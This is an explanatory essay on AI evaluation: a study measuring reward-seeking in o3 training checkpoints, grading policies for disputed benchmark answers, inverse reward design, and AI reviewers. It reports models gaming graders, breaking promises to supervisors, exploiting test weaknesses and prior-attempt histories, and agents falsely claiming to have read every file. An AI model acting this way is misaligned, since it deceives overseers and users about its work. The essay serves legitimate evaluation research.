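When a checker rewards what its developers intend, a model that pursues the intent and a model that pursues the reward can behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether the model's behavior changed to match.

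Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so a copy could not simply imitate an example.

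The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
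|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more when it believed the opposite, so it was not simply less honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The team also used preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

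This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It also depends on implanted beliefs, and the extra training may have changed the models in other ways. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and checked whether the method identified that party. It usually did, but it worked less well on a model trained to please users.

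The study does not show that faulty checkers cause this preference, because the researchers did not vary the error rate of o3's checkers. A model might learn to anticipate its grader even if every verdict were correct, because doing so would still help it earn rewards. A faulty checker adds another incentive, because on some tasks the model earns rewards by following the grader but not by doing what the developers wanted.

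Two other models give more direct evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained them on programming tasks where they could earn rewards without solving the problems. In one coding test, the first model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. But the original models had not had the extra training at all, so some of the increase could have come from reinforcement learning in general. The trained models had also exploited a weakness in their tests, which is different from having correct answers rejected.

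A direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with sound tests and one with tests that reject some correct solutions. Højmark and colleagues' method could then measure whether the second copy was more inclined than the first to side with its grader.

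## How evaluators can handle a correct answer that breaks the rule

When a checker rejects a correct answer, the recorded score is wrong, but changing the score can introduce new errors. The evaluator may check one system's answers more carefully than the others', or fix wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. Benchmark teams usually leave the rule unchanged, regrade answers by hand, retire the benchmark, or have experts judge each result as a whole.

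### Four policies

Freezing the rule, as Formal Conjectures does with each published set, holds every system to the same standard. Developers cannot raise their scores by arguing with the grader, and this year's results remain comparable with last year's.

The comparison is fair only if the faults affect every system equally, and sometimes they don't. Anthropic describes an example from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction therefore did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. If METR had kept this rule unchanged, its ranking would have continued to place models lower for following instructions.

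Evaluators can restore credit by regrading answers by hand, without rerunning the system. This takes little work when there are few failures to read, as with Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. But people who regrade often know which system they are helping, and they may never check its competitors' failures as carefully.

Retiring a benchmark makes sense when it has too many faults to repair or when models have memorized the answers. OpenAI gave both reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. But the replacement can be just as bad. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation within five months. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

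Teams also retire tasks that have become too easy. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real work from the research group Epoch AI and judged it by the standards for human staff. They removed a basic chart-making task because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This saves effort, but if a team drops every task that models master, the average score will always make the models look unready. Anthropic instead recommends moving such tasks into a regression suite, a set of tasks that a system should already pass and that developers rerun to check whether a change has broken anything.

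The fourth policy uses no answer key. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On 220 of these tasks, experts in the occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled results, including one by a human professional. An unexpected method does not lower a model's ranking if the result is good. Experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's results as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar evaluation for the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's freelance projects with work by a paid professional.

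This kind of grading takes a lot of time. Each GDPval comparison took more than an hour on average, and the main results used nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. That is about a year of full-time work for one person. Experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Evaluators could also prefer an incorrect answer, such as a well-designed report with a wrong total. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. A client may reasonably care about both.

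A benchmark team can combine these policies by leaving the published scores alone, reporting regraded scores beside them, and putting corrections in a new version. Experts can then spend their time on the disputed answers.

### A review procedure

A team could handle a disputed answer in five steps:

1. Someone who does not know which system produced the answer checks whether it achieves the task's purpose.
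2. Reviewers decide whether a competent solver could have inferred the requirement that the answer broke.
3. They check whether the system disclosed any departure it knew about.
4. They regrade the answer, exclude the task, or uphold the original mark.
5. The team corrects the rule in a new version and reruns every system.

The reviewer should first write down the task's purpose, before reading the disputed answer, because a persuasive answer can change a reader's idea of what the task was for. Hiding the checker's verdict from the reviewer also helps. Hiding the system's identity is harder. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. They left the style alone because changing it would have altered the work under review. For code, a team can usually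 delete the comments and run every program through the same formatter.

The second step depends on what the system received, including any files it could open. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and that the description makes clear everything the grader checks. A team can test whether a requirement, such as a filename, was clear by giving the same material to several programmers. If nine out of ten choose the required filename, a solver could have inferred it, but if they choose six different names, the requirement was hidden.

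Disclosure matters when a system knowingly departs from an instruction, because it lets the user decide whether to accept the result. A wrong answer is still wrong if the system discloses the departure. A system that could not have known about a hidden requirement has nothing to disclose.

Reviewers should look for disclosure in the record of the run as well as in the system's final report. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it did not tell the user, often claiming to have read everything.

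The findings then lead to a decision:

| What the reviewers find | Decision |
|---|---|
| The answer does not achieve the purpose | Uphold the failing mark |
| It achieves the purpose and broke only a requirement that a solver could not have inferred | Regrade it as correct |
| It achieves the purpose but broke a requirement that the prompt stated or clearly implied | Uphold the mark, unless the requirement was a mistake and the system openly departed from it |
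| Qualified reviewers disagree about the purpose | Exclude the task from the main score and report the result under each reading |

If the team changes only the checker, it can apply the new checker to every system's stored answers. If it changes the prompt, it has to run the systems again, because they might behave differently. Opus 4.5, for example, stopped using the airline loopholes once the policy included an explanation of its purpose. Some older models may no longer be available to rerun, and their scores should stay listed under the old version of the test.

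In the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, the test requires a function name that the issue doesn't hint at. A patch that draws the right diagrams without using that name still achieves the task's purpose, so reviewers should regrade it, and the new test should check the diagrams.

Reasonable reviewers disagree about whether the airline in τ²-bench would object to the upgrade, so evaluators should exclude the task. The next version of the policy should state whether an agent may upgrade a ticket in order to change the flight.

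### The rule as evidence of intent

Reviewers often cannot ask a rule's author what the rule was for, so they have to infer its purpose from the rule itself and from what they know about how the author came to write it. AI researchers have studied a similar problem for robots.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land that has only dirt and grass, so the reward function (the formula that scores the robot's behavior) has no penalty for lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward function literally, it may drive straight into it.

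They propose that the robot should treat the reward function as an observation about what Alice wants and not as the definition of it. The robot assumes that Alice chose a function that works well in the situations she had in mind. In simplified form, the model is

P(written rule | intent) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is how well the behavior that the rule produces in those situations serves the intent, and β measures how good the author is at writing rules. If β is zero, the rule is no evidence of intent at all. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to work backward:

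P(intent | written rule) ∝ P(written rule | intent) × P(intent).

For example, Alice may want the robot to treat lava like any other ground, or she may want a penalty of 100 points for touching it. The training land had no lava, so V is the same for both intents and the reward function gives no evidence for one over the other. If the robot initially assigned them equal probability, it still does.

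Suppose each step subtracts one point, and the robot can take either a four-step route with one step on lava or a ten-step detour. The literal reward function scores the routes −4 and −10, so the robot takes the lava route. If it allows for a 50% chance of the 100-point penalty, the lava route's expected score falls to −54, and the detour is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the robot risk-averse. In their simulations, such a robot avoided lava even when its designer had not built a way to recognize it.

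An evaluator can reason in the same way about a test. The Pylint contributor wrote a test for a single patch, which already contained a function called `get_annotation`. Calling the function by name would have worked whether or not the contributor cared about the name, so the test is almost no evidence that the name matters. The wording of a rule is much better evidence when the author clearly considered the case, as Fefferman did when he wrote separate conditions for the outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem.

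Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. In both, what someone could have said but didn't is part of the evidence for what they meant. For example, a listener who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, explains that the method needs a prior, meaning a set of possible intents and an initial probability for each. If the set leaves out the real intent, the calculation cannot recover it. An evaluator also has to know which situations the author had in mind, and few benchmarks record this. Authors could make later disputes easier to settle by publishing a short list of the cases they considered.

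### Incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same difficulty in agreements between people. A *complete contract* would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that nobody can write one for an AI system, partly because there are too many situations to list.

People can work with incomplete contracts because they rely on things outside the text, such as law and custom. If a homeowner hires someone to paint a fence on Saturday and it rains, both will normally understand that the painter should wait, even though the agreement doesn't mention rain. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, proposes research on AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on context outside the contract.

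But a system that is free to reinterpret its rules is harder to hold to them. Anyone can check whether an airline's agent broke a written rule by comparing the record with the policy. If the agent may act on its own view of what the airline wants, a reviewer has to dispute that view, and a capable model can find a plausible purpose for almost anything it did. Training may make this worse by favoring whichever interpretation earns the reward.

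Inverse reward design avoids part of this problem because the robot's uncertainty makes it more cautious. The robot only declines to do something that Alice never considered, which breaks none of the rules she wrote. A developer could apply the same limit more generally, letting a system act on its view of the intent to do less than the wording allows but requiring it to ask before doing more. An airline agent would then ask before using the upgrade to get around the ban, and it would not break a rule merely because the rule seemed pointless.

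This limit has a drawback too, because the agent would sometimes refuse help that the airline would have given, and during a benchmark there is often nobody to ask. A benchmark can reduce this problem by letting the agent stop and report a conflict. That option sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models in ImpossibleBench.

A painter in a contract dispute doesn't get to settle what the contract meant, because a court can decide. Similarly, an evaluator can expect the system to follow the rule and report any problem, while reviewers decide whether to reinterpret the rule. Reviewers need limits too, since they might also interpret the rule's purpose in a way that suits them. If they write down the purpose in advance and publish their reasons, other people can check whether they treated every system alike.

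### Reviewing passes as well as failures

Reviewers start with the failures because that is where false rejections are. A strong model's failures are especially likely to come from a faulty rule, as the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam showed. But reviewing only failures can't lower a score, because wrong answers that the rule accepted go unchecked.

Take 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. The checker rejects eight of the correct answers and accepts five of the 20 wrong ones. The score then depends on which answers people review:

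| Answers reviewed | Correct answers credited | Wrong answers credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Failures only | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Passes only | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| All | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The uncorrected score is three points too low. After reviewers carefully check every failure, it is five points too high. The review has therefore made the score less accurate, although every change was right.

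More generally, let r be the number of false rejections and a the number of false acceptances. The original score is off by a − r, and reviewing only the failures leaves it too high by a. The review therefore makes the score less accurate whenever 0 < r < 2a, as it does here, where r is 8 and 2a is 10.

The December 2025 regrading of CORE-Bench had this weakness. SWE-ABS, which retested only patches that had passed, had the reverse one.

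When there are too many passes to read, reviewers can estimate how many are wrong from a random sample. If they read 20 of the 77 passes in the example and find one wrong, they can estimate that about four of the 77 are wrong. A small sample can easily mislead, though. A sample of 20 has a 21% chance of including none of the five wrong answers, while a sample of 40 has about a 2% chance.

The team should also review the same share of each system's answers. If two systems both give the answers in the table, but the team reviews only one system's failures, that system will appear to lead by eight points.

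### AI reviewers

Human reviewers cannot read every answer on a large benchmark, so teams increasingly use AI models to help, and these models are getting better at finding mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors models could detect in research papers on public policy. Early reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99% of the errors in a set of papers with one error each.

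That figure does not include false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured with a different model. Suppose a checker gives 1,000 verdicts, 20 of them wrong, and an AI reviewer finds all 20 but also objects to 5% of the correct verdicts. It will flag 69 verdicts, 49 of them mistakenly. The AI reviewer is still useful because a person can read 69 cases much faster than 1,000, but the team should not change scores based only on its objections.

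AI reviewers may also favor their own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models Hong tested met the standard for an Epoch employee. A newer model will not necessarily be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it.

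A model's bias toward its own answers would raise its scores if it helped regrade them. If it prefers its rejected answer to a better reference answer, it will wrongly report that the rejection was a mistake. To reduce this bias, a team can use a reviewer model from another company and hide where each answer came from, although the reviewer may still recognize a familiar style.

A model may also misunderstand why a run failed. In the earlier Epoch tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was evaluating too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer of a faulty benchmark has to avoid the same mistake.

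Adding a person at the end does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in data analysis work with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The work included several decisions with two defensible options, and the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor in each. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of these analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterward, only 15% of the specialists mentioned the agent in any answer.

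In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the researcher who read AI agents' summaries judged fewer tasks broken than the engineers did. The same kind of deference could explain this difference, although the engineers may simply have been stricter.

These findings do not rule out AI reviewers, because Hong's tasks required judging the quality of open-ended work, while many disputes over tests and answer keys involve evidence that a person can check. A model that objects to a test can supply a program that meets the description but fails the test, and a model that objects to an answer key can supply a calculation or a published source. When the question is what a task was for, people should make the final decision and should record their own view before reading the model's.

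### Guidance for benchmark authors

Benchmark authors can prevent many disputes before publication. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), is built around two conditions. *Task validity* means that a system should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader should report success if and only if the system succeeded. A third part covers what benchmark authors should publish about their methods and limitations.

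The two conditions distinguish faults that can look alike. If a checker rejects a correct patch, the benchmark lacks outcome validity. If an agent finds the right answer in an old file without doing the analysis, the grader may be right to accept it, but the task no longer measures the intended ability.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how a team can apply the checklist. In its benchmark, agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. The researchers first tried the benchmark on unmodified code and blocked the shortcuts this revealed. A separate agent now uses a standard program to score each result on data the first agent cannot reach. Another agent checks every run for attempts to game the evaluation, and the researchers compared its judgments with people's. They say the main thing missing is a comparison with human researchers.

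Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations recommends that evaluators write a reference solution and confirm that it passes every grader, which proves that the task is possible. If a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, they should suspect the task first. A system with even a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 100 independent attempts in a row less than 1% of the time. The guide also recommends giving partial credit on tasks with several parts and letting an AI grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

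Anthropic's guide recommends grading what an agent produces rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author did not expect. This reduces false rejections, but a grader that checks only the product can miss a shortcut. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the stored history of previous attempts. The guide therefore also recommends starting each attempt in a clean environment and reading the records of many runs. When the product is correct, an evaluator can use the record to decide whether the pass is evidence of ability.

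*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that authors define what they want to measure and analyze the errors systems make. A written definition gives later reviewers something to consult besides the tests.

Outside reviewers can check whether authors have followed such advice. Epoch AI launched a program of benchmark reviews in October 2026, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. In a later issue that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others because they did not provide enough information.
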